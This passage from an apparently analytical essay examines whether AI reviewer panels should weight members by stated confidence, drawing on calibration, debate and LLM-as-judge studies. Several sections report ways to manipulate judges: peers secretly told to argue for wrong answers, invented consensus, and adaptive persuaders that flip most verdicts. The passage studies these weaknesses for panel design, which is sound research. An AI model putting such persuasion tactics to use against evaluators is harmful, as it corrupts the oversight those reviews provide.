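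Five of the models were reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. The six chat models were DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1. The two groups made almost equally good guesses on LifeEval but differed greatly in calibration:

| | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance that the guess was in range | 54.2% | 52.8% |
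| Average stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation between stated and true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Increase in overconfidence with difficulty (slope) | 0.17 | 0.73 |

A slope of about 1 means a model's confidence hardly changes with difficulty. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996. Its average confidence was 79.8%, compared with 49.8% for Claude Sonnet 4, whose guesses were slightly better.

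For a panel, the difference in slopes may matter more than the average overconfidence. If all reviewers overstated their confidence equally on hard items, their relative confidence would still be informative. But in a panel that mixed these two groups, the reasoning models would lower their confidence on a hard item and the chat models mostly wouldn't. Weighting by confidence would then favor the models that hadn't adjusted for the difficulty.

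### Do weaker models overrate themselves more?

Human beginners are said to overestimate their own ability more than experts do, which is known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. Ghosh and Panday (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, report the same pattern in four models, each of which answered 6,000 questions:

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
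| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9% | 99.5% | 0.185 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.4% | 86.0% | 0.122 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.9% | 97.9% | 0.272 |
| Kimi K2 | 23.3% | 95.7% | 0.726 |

The pattern depends on Kimi K2. Among the other three models, the most accurate was not the best calibrated. Kimi K2's figures look wrong. It scored 6.6% on HellaSwag, a four-option test where guessing would score 25%, so the researchers' software may have misread its answers. Ghosh and Panday also report a standard deviation of 41 points for Claude Haiku 4.5's confidence, which is impossible because numbers between 0 and 100 with a mean of 86 can't have a standard deviation above about 35.

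Even reliable data showing that less accurate models are more overconfident wouldn't necessarily mean that they are worse at judging themselves. If every model states about 95% confidence on every question, the least accurate one will be the most overconfident simply because it is wrong more often. This uniform confidence still harms a panel, because weak reviewers get as much weight as strong ones.

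In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict their success before attempting a task. On 1,140 Python programming tasks, every Llama, GPT and Claude model tested overestimated how many it would solve. Most still did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

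The models learned little from their failures. In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered them nine programming contracts in a row, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. The researchers chose the contracts so that each model could fulfil half of them. After eight contracts, all the models still predicted success more than half the time, even though they could see the results of the contracts they had accepted. Several Claude Sonnet models made more money as they went along, but mainly because they accepted fewer contracts, as their ability to tell which ones they could fulfil hardly improved.

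### The confidence of AI reviewers

A reviewer rates a verdict on someone else's work, which may be easier or harder than predicting its own success. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, had ten models judge whether 2,700 texts were faithful to their sources. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on the faithful texts and on the unfaithful ones. The calibration error is a version of ECE whose bins hold equal numbers of answers. All figures are percentages:

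| Judge | Balanced accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error with revised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 8.0 | 4.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 81.3 | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.9 | 9.1 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.4 | 9.7 | 7.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.5 | 10.2 | 8.1 |
| o1 | 80.6 | 11.0 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.7 | 11.2 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.3 | 12.7 | 9.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.3 | 13.1 | 11.2 |
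| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.7 | 17.7 | 13.5 |

The judges were about equally accurate, but the largest calibration error was more than twice the smallest. The revised prompt included a warning that the judge had been overconfident in the past and an instruction to argue for both verdicts before choosing. It reduced calibration error for all ten judges, and almost all of the improvement came from the warning. It also made the five older models and Gemini 3.1 Pro slightly less accurate, and the other four newer models slightly more accurate.

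The warning is a cheap way to improve calibration, but it did not bring the judges closer together. Their errors spanned 9.7 points before the change and 10.2 points after it. (Unequal errors don't prove that the judges' numbers mean different things, since two judges could share a scale and use different parts of it.)

Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*. They gave six judges 9,852 items and asked whether each item contained a particular kind of error, such as a false fact or a broken instruction. GPT-6 Sol wrote out its own probabilities. The other five, including GPT-6 Luna, were "decision models", which return a probability for each allowed verdict instead of generating text.

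GPT-6 Sol was the most accurate judge on three of the five kinds of error. Its expected calibration error was 0.157. It gave at least 90% confidence to 88% of all its verdicts and to 69% of its wrong ones. Since it was right roughly 80% of the time overall, these figures imply that about 84% of its verdicts with at least 90% confidence were right, compared with only about half of the rest. A designer could reasonably treat a GPT-6 Sol verdict below 90% confidence as close to a coin toss.

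GPT-6 Luna had an ECE of 0.187, and the other four decision models had ECEs between 0.083 and 0.136. For all five, confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones moderately well, with an average AUROC between 0.67 and 0.73. It was at least somewhat informative for every judge and every kind of error.

But the same stated confidence corresponded to different levels of accuracy on different tasks. When GPT-6 Luna checked texts against a source document, its accuracy was below 50% at every confidence level from 55% to 95%. Across the decision models, the dataset explained 58% of the variation in overconfidence and the choice of model explained 15%. A designer who knows how far to trust a judge on one kind of work therefore can't assume the same for another.

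Liu, Xue and colleagues used confidence without comparing it between judges. The most accurate of three decision models decides each case unless its confidence is among its own lowest, for example in the bottom 20% or 30%, when it passes the case on. This raised balanced accuracy by 1.9 to 3.3 points on three kinds of error and by less than a point on the other two. Each judge's confidence must tend to be higher when it is right than when it is wrong, but the scores need not be comparable between judges. However, the researchers used correct answers to choose which judge went first.

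More cautious confidence scores are not necessarily more useful. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) compared GPT-6 Sol with Jev, one of the decision models in the previous study, on medical questions. GPT-6 Sol gave a probability of at least 0.9 in 76% of its errors, while Jev did so in only 14%. Yet Jev's caution did not let users accept more answers at a given level of accuracy. Jev also made more errors in total, 346 against 237.

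Smaller judges do much worse. Afrin and Shihab asked 13 judges for the probability that another model's answer was correct, in eight areas from mathematics to summarisation. They graded these probabilities by Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect). Lower is better, and a judge that always said 50% would score 0.25. Eight open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters averaged 0.414, four newer ones with 7 to 9 billion averaged 0.299, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.232. Taken at face value, most of these judges' probabilities were therefore worse than always saying 50%. A common correction learned in one area made the eight smallest judges' probabilities worse in another area about a third of the time. Using 16 labelled items from the new area usually helped.

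Token probabilities are not a dependable substitute. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) found that token probabilities exceeded 0.999 when judges had to give their verdicts in a structured format. For three sizes of Qwen3.5, they tended to be higher on wrong verdicts than on right ones, with an AUROC between 0.32 and 0.49. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) tested whether token confidence could identify the items on which most judges in a panel of 5 to 17 were wrong. The AUROC was 0.50 to 0.72 across five benchmarks. The paper points out that confidence cannot reveal an error when judges with a common bias agree confidently on the wrong verdict.

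### Newer models on different tasks

Results for models released since mid-2026 are better on some tasks and no better on others. GPT-5.6 Sol shows how wide the range can be. These are its mean confidence minus its accuracy, in percentage points:

| Task | Overconfidence |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether a portrait is AI-generated | +0.1 |
| Matching three short texts to their authors' ages and genders | +1 |
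| Answering questions as an agent | about +16 |
| Settling open conjectures in geometry (Sol Ultra version) | +51 |

*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that most of the models studied were overconfident in June, by as much as 29 points for Llama 4 Maverick. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 were almost perfectly calibrated on average, and Claude Fable 5 was underconfident by 5.7 points.

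*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence on the agent task was about 98%, while its accuracy was about 82%. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried. Across models from six companies, 72% of wrong answers had a stated confidence of at least 80%.

The conjectures are an extreme case. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open problems it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. It gave itself a 61.7% chance on average but settled 10.3% of them. Choosing problems this way tends to favor those whose difficulty the model underestimates, so the gap would probably be smaller on problems someone else picked.

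The hard-easy effect explains the results on the conjectures but not all the results in the table. GPT-5.6 Sol was much more overconfident on the agent task than on the text-matching task, even though it was right more often on the agent task (82% against 63%).

Stated confidence was also not comparable between models on the text-matching task. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, DeepSeek V4 stated 88% confidence and was right 23% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 stated 67% and was right 94% of the time. The log-odds formula would give DeepSeek V4 a weight of 1.99 and Claude Fable 5 a weight of 0.71, so one DeepSeek reviewer would outvote two Claude reviewers. The study used only three texts, and the teenager's was unusually formal. The task resembles Koriat's misleading questions, on which the more confident of two people was usually wrong. The study can't show how often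 such a reversal would happen in ordinary reviewing.

Labelling text for social science is closer to a reviewer's usual work. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, found a median expected calibration error (ECE) across 15 tasks of 0.066 for Claude Opus 5, 0.073 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.075 for Claude Sonnet 5. The other 16 general-purpose models they tested all did worse than Jev, whose median was 0.157. Confidence scores from a panel of the three Claude models would be more comparable than those from most panels, though a low average error can still hide large errors on single tasks.

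Confidence weighting does not protect a panel when none of the options is correct. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) removed the correct option from some legal questions and allowed the models to abstain. GPT-6 Luna chose a wrong option 60% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 91%.

### The effect of reasoning training

Michael and colleagues suggest that ordinary training may cause some overconfidence. Developers often train models on human ratings of their answers, and if raters prefer a confident tone, the models learn to sound confident.

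Training a model to reason seems to improve its calibration on some tasks. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared models at successive stages of this training. Calibration on reasoning problems improved when the models learned from examples of worked reasoning, and again with reinforcement learning. On factual questions, however, reasoning models said "I don't know" much less often. Models also tended to be more confident when their reasoning was short.

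Barkan and colleagues found that reasoning models were no better than other models, and in some cases worse, at predicting whether they would fix real software bugs, a task that takes many steps. The researchers had expected reasoning models to do better. All the Claude Sonnet models, with or without reasoning, became more overconfident as they worked.

The strong results on LifeEval may therefore be due more to the task than to reasoning models in general. A model that knows roughly how long people live can calculate the probability that its estimate is within five years. It can't calculate the chance that it has overlooked a bug in the same way, and reviewing code or an argument seems closer to looking for bugs than to estimating lifespans. The reasoning and chat models tested on LifeEval also differed in age and size, so reasoning training may not account for the whole difference between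 them.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Developers can also train for calibration directly. One method rewards a model with log w if its answer is right and log(1 − w) if it is wrong, where w is its stated confidence. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p log w + (1 − p) log(1 − w).

The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence, w, equals the chance that the answer is right, p. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% has an expected reward of −0.61, compared with −0.93 for stating 95%. The method also rewards discrimination, which means stating higher confidence on the answers that are more likely to be right. A model that states 90% on half of its answers and 50% on the other half, and is right at those rates, averages −0.51, compared with −0.61 for an equally accurate model that states 70% every time.

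In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this reward to train agents for discussion. Five copies of one model answered a question, stated their confidence from 0 to 10, and revised their answers over several rounds after seeing everyone's answers and confidence scores. The training also rewarded correct revised answers, so the agents learned both to state their own confidence and to use the confidence of others.

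Zhu and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for why this should help. In their model of debate, each agent keeps a count for every possible answer and, in each round, adds one to an answer's count for every agent that gave it. Belief in the correct answer then does not change on average. If agents add the stated confidence instead, two correct agents with confidence 9 outweigh three wrong ones with confidence 5, by 18 to 15. Zhu and colleagues prove that belief in the correct answer then rises on average if more confident answers are more likely to be right.

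They tested two small models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. These are the percentages of correct answers, averaged over six sets of questions:

| Method | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote without debate | 74.3 | 68.5 |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| Debate after confidence training | 75.5 | 70.9 |
| Diverse start, trained on accuracy only | 74.0 | 70.0 |
| Diverse start, with confidence training | 76.0 | 70.8 |

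With a diverse start, each debate began with the five most varied of ten candidate answers. The last two rows differ only in the confidence reward, which added 2.0 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama. Confidence training also beat the majority vote on two sets of questions that the agents had not trained on. The gains are real but modest, and a debate of five agents over five rounds requires about five times as many answers as the vote.

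The agents in each debate were copies of one model with the same training, so an 8 from one meant much the same as an 8 from another. A panel of different models would lack this advantage unless all of them had been trained to use the scale the same way. The training also needs questions with known answers. A designer whose work has none would have to train the reviewers on other tasks. It is uncertain how much of the calibration would carry over, given the shifts that Liu, Xue and colleagues measured between datasets.

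## Perceived confidence: tone, role and persistence

Zhu and colleagues showed every agent the others' confidence scores. Reviewers often read one another's arguments without these scores and have to guess how sure the others are. Perceived confidence is how certain a reviewer appears to the rest of the panel, based on its tone, its assigned role and whether it keeps its answer when others object.

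### A hesitant expert and a fluent guesser

Suppose two reviewers disagree about a code patch. Reviewer A has traced a bug and is privately 95% confident that the patch should be rejected, but writes, "I may be missing some context, but the loop seems to skip the last record." Reviewer B has found no evidence for or against the patch and is only 55% confident that it should be accepted, but writes, "The patch is correct and follows the standard pattern." If both numbers are calibrated, the log-odds formula gives A a weight of 2.94 and B a weight of 0.20. A third reviewer who sees only the two messages may well think B is more confident.

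A designer who has the private numbers can still weight A and B correctly. But if the third reviewer has read B's message and adopted its verdict, the designer has two votes for "accept", and the third reviewer's may add no information to B's.

The distinction also affects how to read Bause and colleagues' main result, that confident agents gain influence. In the main text they rule out any explicit sharing of probabilities, but in the appendix they describe instructions to exchange a distribution over the answers along with the reasoning, though the prompt printed there mentions only reasoning and answers. If the agents did see one another's probabilities, the result is weak evidence about the effect of tone.

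### Doctors, mathematicians and rookies

That study's evidence on perceived confidence comes mostly from role prompts. Bause and colleagues told agents to act as a teacher, a mathematician, a doctor, a careless student or a rookie. They described the doctor as having "profound medical knowledge" and having saved many lives, and the rookie as having no talent for anything and always making mistakes. Agents' influence and the weights their peers gave them varied by role. Roles seemed to affect the weights more than communication styles did, with similar tendencies in all three language models.

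Role may affect an agent's influence because it affects how well the agent argues. Two of the five prompts tell the agent to make mistakes, and peers would be right to discount an agent that obeys and argues badly. Yet the role prompts hardly changed the accuracy of the agents' averaged initial answers on MMLU-Pro, which went from 80.4% to 80.5% for GPT-5.4 Mini, from 56.9% to 55.7% for Qwen2.5-14B and from 69.5% to 70.0% for Qwen2.5-72B, although an average of five could still hide two weak members. Role also helped to predict influence in a regression that already included competence, but the measure of competence doesn't capture how good an agent's argument was.

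In this experiment, agents seem more likely to have trusted the doctor for its tone than for its title. Each agent's role was part of its own instructions, so its peers could learn it only if the agent mentioned it. An agent playing a rookie probably hedges and apologises, and one playing a respected doctor probably doesn't. For a panel, trusting the tone is no better than trusting the title unless one of them predicts which agent is right.

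An experiment could separate these explanations by showing agents the same message labelled as a doctor's, as a rookie's and without a label. Any difference in influence would come from the label. To remove tone as well as the label, a separate model could rewrite every argument in the same neutral style. If the "doctor" still persuaded more peers, its arguments would have to be better, or at least more persuasive. Bause and colleagues did not run these tests.

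Their expert prompts mix knowledge and tone in the same way. The science and engineering expert is told to give precise answers with minimal ambiguity, while the social science expert is told to acknowledge uncertainty and avoid overconfidence. If the first gains more influence, the reason may be its tone rather than its knowledge.

### Labels, length and rhetoric

In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), an AI judge with access to a database confirmed that all 200 rows had been moved correctly and scored the work 0.99. When the judge also saw a false cue from an "expert" pre-screening, it still confirmed the 200 rows but lowered the score to 0.70 and failed the work. The example doesn't separate the effect of the word "expert" from the effect of the rest of the cue.

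Agents can also gain influence without any label. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, had one model make a decision after reading the opinions of five peers. The researchers secretly told some of the peers to argue for a wrong answer. These peers were better at misleading the deciding model when they ran on a more capable model, such as GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o mini, even though the deciding model wasn't told which model they ran on.

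On several tasks, wrong peers running on Qwen2.5-14B also misled Qwen models more than wrong peers running on GPT-4o did. Ko and colleagues suggest that a similar style makes an argument more persuasive. If so, two reviewers from the same model family on a mixed panel might sway each other more than the other reviewers sway them.

Longer arguments were also more persuasive. When a single wrong peer wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on a test for social bias fell by 3 to 4 points. Qwen2.5-14B lost about 10 points on the questions whose text gave enough information to answer them, and almost nothing on the ambiguous ones. Appeals to credibility or logic had no extra effect on the smaller model, but they lowered the larger one's accuracy on exam questions and, by up to 7 points, on the ambiguous bias questions. The models are old and mostly small, and the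 results vary too much for a designer to predict which reviewer would be misled by which style.

### How AI judges read hedged answers

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested tone on its own. The researchers added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" or "very confidently" to answers while leaving the content unchanged. Judges then chose the correct one of two answers. These are the percentages they got right:

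| Judge | No added phrases | Correct answer hedged, wrong one assertive | Correct answer assertive, wrong one hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 52.2 | 89.4 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 77.3 | 63.4 | 88.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 88.5 | 75.8 | 93.5 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 92.9 | 88.8 | 93.1 |
| GPT-4o | 93.3 | 90.3 | 94.8 |

The stronger judges were less affected, but GPT-4o was much more sensitive when it marked single answers against a reference. It accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers in plain form but only 73.7% in hedged form. Human judges marking answers from the same test scored 87.3% on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones.

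Assertive phrases didn't help an answer compared with plain wording, and most judges marked them down slightly. The assertive answer's advantage in the table therefore comes mainly from the penalty on the hedged one. In ordinary reviewing, a hedge can be a fair reason for doubt because a reviewer that hedges may know less. That doesn't justify the penalty GPT-4o applied when it was given the reference answer, since it could check the hedged answer directly. The hesitant expert in the example above could face the same penalty, as could any reviewer trained by its developer to admit uncertainty.

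*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), a more recent test, did find a gain from assertiveness. Making one of two candidates sound more confident shifted the probability of the judges' verdicts by 0.04 to 0.11 under an ordinary prompt. How much tone counts depends heavily on the designer's instructions, since one alternative prompt cut the shift to 0.02 or less and another raised it to between 0.08 and 0.14.

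### Changing a verdict under challenge

A reviewer also looks confident when it refuses to move. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, measured how often nine models keep their verdicts when someone objects. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.1, and they judged safety, toxicity, political answers and whether a text was AI-generated. After each verdict, the researchers sent up to ten challenges of one kind. These are the percentages of yes/no verdicts that had changed:

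| Challenge | After one | After ten |
|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0 | 26.7 |
| A counterargument | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| A claim of expert authority | 21.5 | 26.0 |
| An invented consensus of other reviewers | 32.3 | 43.5 |
| Arguments another model adapts to the conversation | 30.5 | 54.5 |

Repeating a counterargument or a claim of authority added little persuasive effect, but the adaptive persuader, which could find a new argument each time, had more success as it continued. An invented consensus was the most effective opening. This is a concern for panels because reviewers regularly learn that others disagree with them.

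In the paper's headline figures, judges changed 25–71% of their verdicts under scripted challenges and 62–91% with the adaptive persuader. These ranges match the averages across all nine judges on different tasks, so they don't show how much the models differ. Averaged over tasks and types of pressure, Grok 4.1 in its reasoning mode changed about 19% of its verdicts and GPT-5 about 58%. The researchers had also picked borderline items. On an ordinary sample from one safety dataset, scripted challenges changed 5 to 13 percentage points fewer verdicts, but the adaptive persuader was just as effective.

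Asking a judge the same question again is a poor test of whether it will keep its verdict when challenged. Of the nine judges, Claude Opus 4.6 was the steadiest when the researchers repeated or trivially altered the prompt, changing 2% of its verdicts, but it changed 44% under sustained pressure. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) likewise treats susceptibility to challenge after a verdict as a separate weakness that measures of static agreement miss. Kim and Khashabi, in *Challenging the Evaluator*, found that models endorse a counterargument more readily when a user raises it after the models have answered than when they see both sides at once.

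When verdicts in *Jagged Judges* changed, they usually got worse. Under the scripted challenges, 56–63% of the changes moved away from the correct label, and with the adaptive persuader 70% did. A judge's firmness could still be evidence that it is right, depending on how accurate it was to begin with. Suppose a judge gets 70 of 100 verdicts right, then changes 18 right verdicts to wrong and 12 wrong ones to right. Its accuracy falls to 64%, but it has changed only 26% of its right verdicts, compared with 40% of its wrong ones, and 74% of the verdicts it kept are right. Holding firm would therefore be weak evidence of being right. If the judge had started at 60% accuracy, the same changes would mean that holding firm was not evidence of being right.

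So a designer might learn something by challenging each reviewer privately and noting which verdicts stay the same. In an open discussion, the challenge also changes the verdicts that the panel counts and, on these figures, makes them less accurate.

### Confidence that rises during debate

Models can also grow surer as they argue. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran debates on policy questions among ten models, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each side gave three speeches, and after each one it privately stated its chance of winning. The averages, in per cent, were:

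| Debate | Opening | Rebuttal | Closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different models | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 |
| A model against its own copy | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 |
| The same, with each side's estimate shown to the other | 63.5 | 69.4 | 74.2 |
| The same, in private, after being told the chance is 50% | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 |

Only one side can win a debate, so the two sides' estimates of their own chances should average 50%. In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides ended up putting their own chances above 75%. Seeing the opponent's estimate made almost no difference. Telling the models that their chance was exactly 50% corrected their opening estimates, but the estimates still rose as the debate went on.

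Part of the overconfidence may come from the timing of the estimates. Each side gave its estimate just after writing a speech and before seeing the opponent's speech from the same round, so it had always seen one more of its own speeches than of its opponent's. This could explain why the estimates were high, but hardly why they rose, because the imbalance is greatest in the opening round, when a side has seen nothing from its opponent.

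The models in these debates were told which side to argue on questions without a correct answer, and they estimated their chances of winning. A reviewer that chooses its own verdict and has no opponent may behave differently. Still, the cooperative discussions that Pokharel and Dantu observed suggest that agents can also become more confident without an opponent.

### Confidence before and after discussion

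In a weighted vote, an increase in confidence from 72.9% to 83.3%, like the one in debates between different models, would raise a reviewer's log-odds weight from 0.99 to 1.61. If every reviewer's weight grew by the same factor, the verdict would stay the same and only the panel's apparent certainty would be wrong. But Prasad and Nguyen found that the size of the increase varied between models, so a vote taken after the debate would favour the models whose confidence rose the most.

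Even if reviewers update perfectly, combining their confidence after they share verdicts can count the same evidence more than once. Suppose "accept" and "reject" start out equally likely, and three reviewers independently conclude "accept", each with a 70% chance of being right. Together their verdicts justify 93% confidence. If they then tell one another their verdicts, each can correctly raise its own confidence to 93%. A designer who then adds up three log-odds weights for 93% will arrive at 99.95%, because the sum counts each verdict three times.

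Capping confidence scores limits the harm from overconfident reviewers. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *CortexDebate* that overconfident agents can dominate a debate when influence depends only on their own confidence, so they cap initial confidence at 0.8. In the log-odds formula, that cap would limit a reviewer's weight to 1.39. However, their method also bases an agent's influence partly on its average confidence over all previous rounds, so an agent that grows more confident as it argues can still gain influence.

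It is safer to record each reviewer's verdict and confidence before it reads anything from the others. The evidence for this is indirect, because none of these experiments compared how well the same reviewers' confidence predicted correct verdicts before and after a discussion. But if one reviewer points to a line of code that the others overlooked, the others' later confidence may be better informed than their first. The designer could then show that line to fresh copies of the reviewers, without the rest of the discussion, and record their verdicts and confidence instead.

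## Does influence justify weight? The argument premise by premise

The argument for weighting AI reviewers by their confidence has four premises:

1. In a discussion, influence goes to the more confident members.
2. On a given item, the more confident reviewer is more likely to be right.
3. Moving weight to that reviewer gains more than the panel loses by averaging less.
4. Confidence stays informative once a reviewer's weight depends on it.

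The designer should therefore weight reviewers by their confidence.

### An unnecessary premise

The premise that confident members gain influence has some support, since Bause and colleagues found this pattern in groups of copies of one language model. But the other three premises lead to the same conclusion without it. A designer should weight by confidence if confident reviewers are more often right, giving them more weight improves the result, and their confidence scores stay informative. This holds even if the reviewers never talk or the least confident one always wins the discussion. If confident reviewers gain influence but are no more often right than the rest, their influence gives the designer no reason to favour them.

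The premise describes how members obtain weight, while the conclusion is about how much they deserve. It would become relevant if groups tended to give influence to the members who deserve it, but teams of language models often don't. Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, found that such teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of their expert member, even when the researchers told them who the expert was. The teams compromised between the expert's view and everyone else's, and larger teams did worse. (Compromising did make them more robust to adversarial input.)

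### Evidence in the arguments

A defender of the argument can reply that members of a discussion also read one another's reasoning. A reviewer that points to a faulty line of code may persuade the others because they look at the line and see the fault. Its influence would then reflect evidence that its confidence score leaves out.

The studies of human groups showed that a correct answer can spread when someone can demonstrate it. *The potential for effective reasoning guides children's preference for small group discussion* describes research on groups in which one member corrected a mistaken majority. The strength of that member's argument, not their confidence, predicted whether the majority changed its mind. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* predicts that confidence matters most in questions of judgement, where arguments are hard to formulate. The reply is therefore stronger when a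 reviewer has found a bug than when it calls an essay unoriginal.

Language models respond to reasoning too. Batra and colleagues showed agents either a disagreeing peer's answer alone or its reasoning with the final answer line removed. For Qwen3.5-9B, the answer alone multiplied the odds of the peer's answer over the agent's own by about 1.8, and the reasoning multiplied them by about 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, reasoning accounted for 69% of the sum of the two effects, compared with 60% for Gemma-4-E4B.

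This doesn't show that the agents could tell good reasoning from bad. Reasoning's share was about as large on questions about values (70% for Qwen) as on questions of knowledge (66%). The same text also had a different effect when its supposed author changed. When Batra and colleagues relabelled a peer's message as the agent's own earlier opinion, the odds that the agent would give the answer in it rose by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7, depending on the model. Moving the message to another place in the prompt had almost no effect.

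Reading other agents' reasoning can also lead agents to abandon a correct answer, even in mathematics, where answers can be checked. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), agents running on the model Ministral abandoned a correct answer 70% of the time after seeing their peers' work on GSM-Hard, a set of arithmetic word problems with large numbers. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that agents who started in a correct majority were still right more than 97% of the time, but most of their peers already agreed with them.

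### Whether influence adds anything to confidence

The defender's reply can be tested by asking whether influence predicts correctness once confidence is known. A researcher could take questions with known answers on which the reviewers at first disagreed, and fit

log-odds(reviewer's first answer is right) = a + b · confidence + c · influence.

If c is zero, the designer learns nothing from a reviewer's influence that they couldn't learn from its confidence. A positive c would support the defender. If c is negative, influential reviewers are right less often than others with the same confidence.

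In Bause and colleagues' regression, competence helped predict which agent would be most influential, even with confidence included as a predictor. Competence meant the probability an agent initially gave to the correct answer, so two equally confident agents differ in competence mainly when one favours the right answer and the other doesn't. The result therefore suggests that agents who were right gained more influence than equally confident agents who were wrong, which is the best evidence for the defender's reply.

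However, the other agents might find the right answer by reconsidering the question themselves, and the Friedkin-Johnsen model would still attribute influence to the agent that had it first. Hao and colleagues could separate these explanations because their agents started from the same first answers and then either reconsidered alone, saw their peers' answers, or saw both the answers and the reasoning. If agents with the right answer gained an advantage mainly when others could read their reasoning, that would be good evidence that the reasoning was responsible.

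The test should also account for how many reviewers gave each answer. When Batra and colleagues' groups of three started with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous, they adopted the majority's answer on 73% to 83% of the questions. Majorities are often right, so influence could predict correctness just because majority members tend to have more of it. The weights that a member's peers give it would also measure persuasion better than π, which partly reflects stubbornness.

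Weighting everyone's initial opinion by π gives the average of the settled opinions, so weighting by influence amounts to holding a discussion and accepting its outcome. Even a clearly positive result would therefore support that policy, which might be a good one, rather than the defender's policy of weighting reviewers by confidence.

### Confidence when reviewers disagree

Weighting reviewers by confidence assumes that the more confident reviewer is more likely to be right. This has to hold on items where reviewers disagree, because when they all agree, any positive weights give the same verdict. The items they agree on are often easy, and everyone is confident and right about them. These items can make confidence look like a good guide overall even if it is a poor one where reviewers disagree.

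The theoretical results in favour of confidence assume this premise. Bause and colleagues assume that an agent's expected error is roughly φ(C), where C is its confidence and φ is a decreasing function. They use the same φ for every agent, so they assume comparability as well as discrimination. Zhu and colleagues' proof about confidence-weighted debate relies on a similar assumption. As the calibration studies showed, whether real reviewers meet the assumption depends on the models and the task.

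### What a panel gains by averaging

Even if the surer reviewer is usually right, giving it more weight has a drawback. Averaging lets errors in opposite directions cancel, and they cancel less when a panel relies mostly on one member.

The size of the benefit follows from a short calculation. Let x_j be the probability that reviewer j gives to "acceptable", and let y be 1 if the work is acceptable and 0 if it isn't. The weights a_j add up to 1, and the panel's answer is the weighted average x̄ = Σ a_j x_j. Each reviewer's error can be split at the panel's answer:

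x_j − y = (x_j − x̄) + (x̄ − y).

Now square both sides and take the weighted average. The cross term is 2(x̄ − y) · Σ a_j(x_j − x̄), which is zero because deviations from an average cancel out. This leaves

(x̄ − y)² = Σ a_j(x_j − y)² − Σ a_j(x_j − x̄)².

The panel's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus their diversity, which is how widely their answers spread around the panel's answer. Bause and colleagues apply the same decomposition to questions with any number of possible answers by summing the squared errors over those possible answers.

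Suppose five reviewers judge an acceptable piece of work. One gives "acceptable" a probability of 0.9, and the other four have no idea and say 0.5. Under equal weights, the average individual error is 0.202 and the diversity is 0.026, so the panel's error is 0.176. If the first reviewer gets all the weight, the average individual error falls to 0.01 and the diversity falls to zero. The shift is well worth making because it cuts the average individual error by 0.192 and the diversity by only 0.026.

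Diversity isn't valuable in itself. A reviewer that gives wild answers increases diversity, but it also increases the average error, usually by more. Zhu and colleagues found almost no correlation between the number of different initial answers and the improvement from debate (0.07 for one model and 0.02 for the other).

### Two theorems about the trade-off

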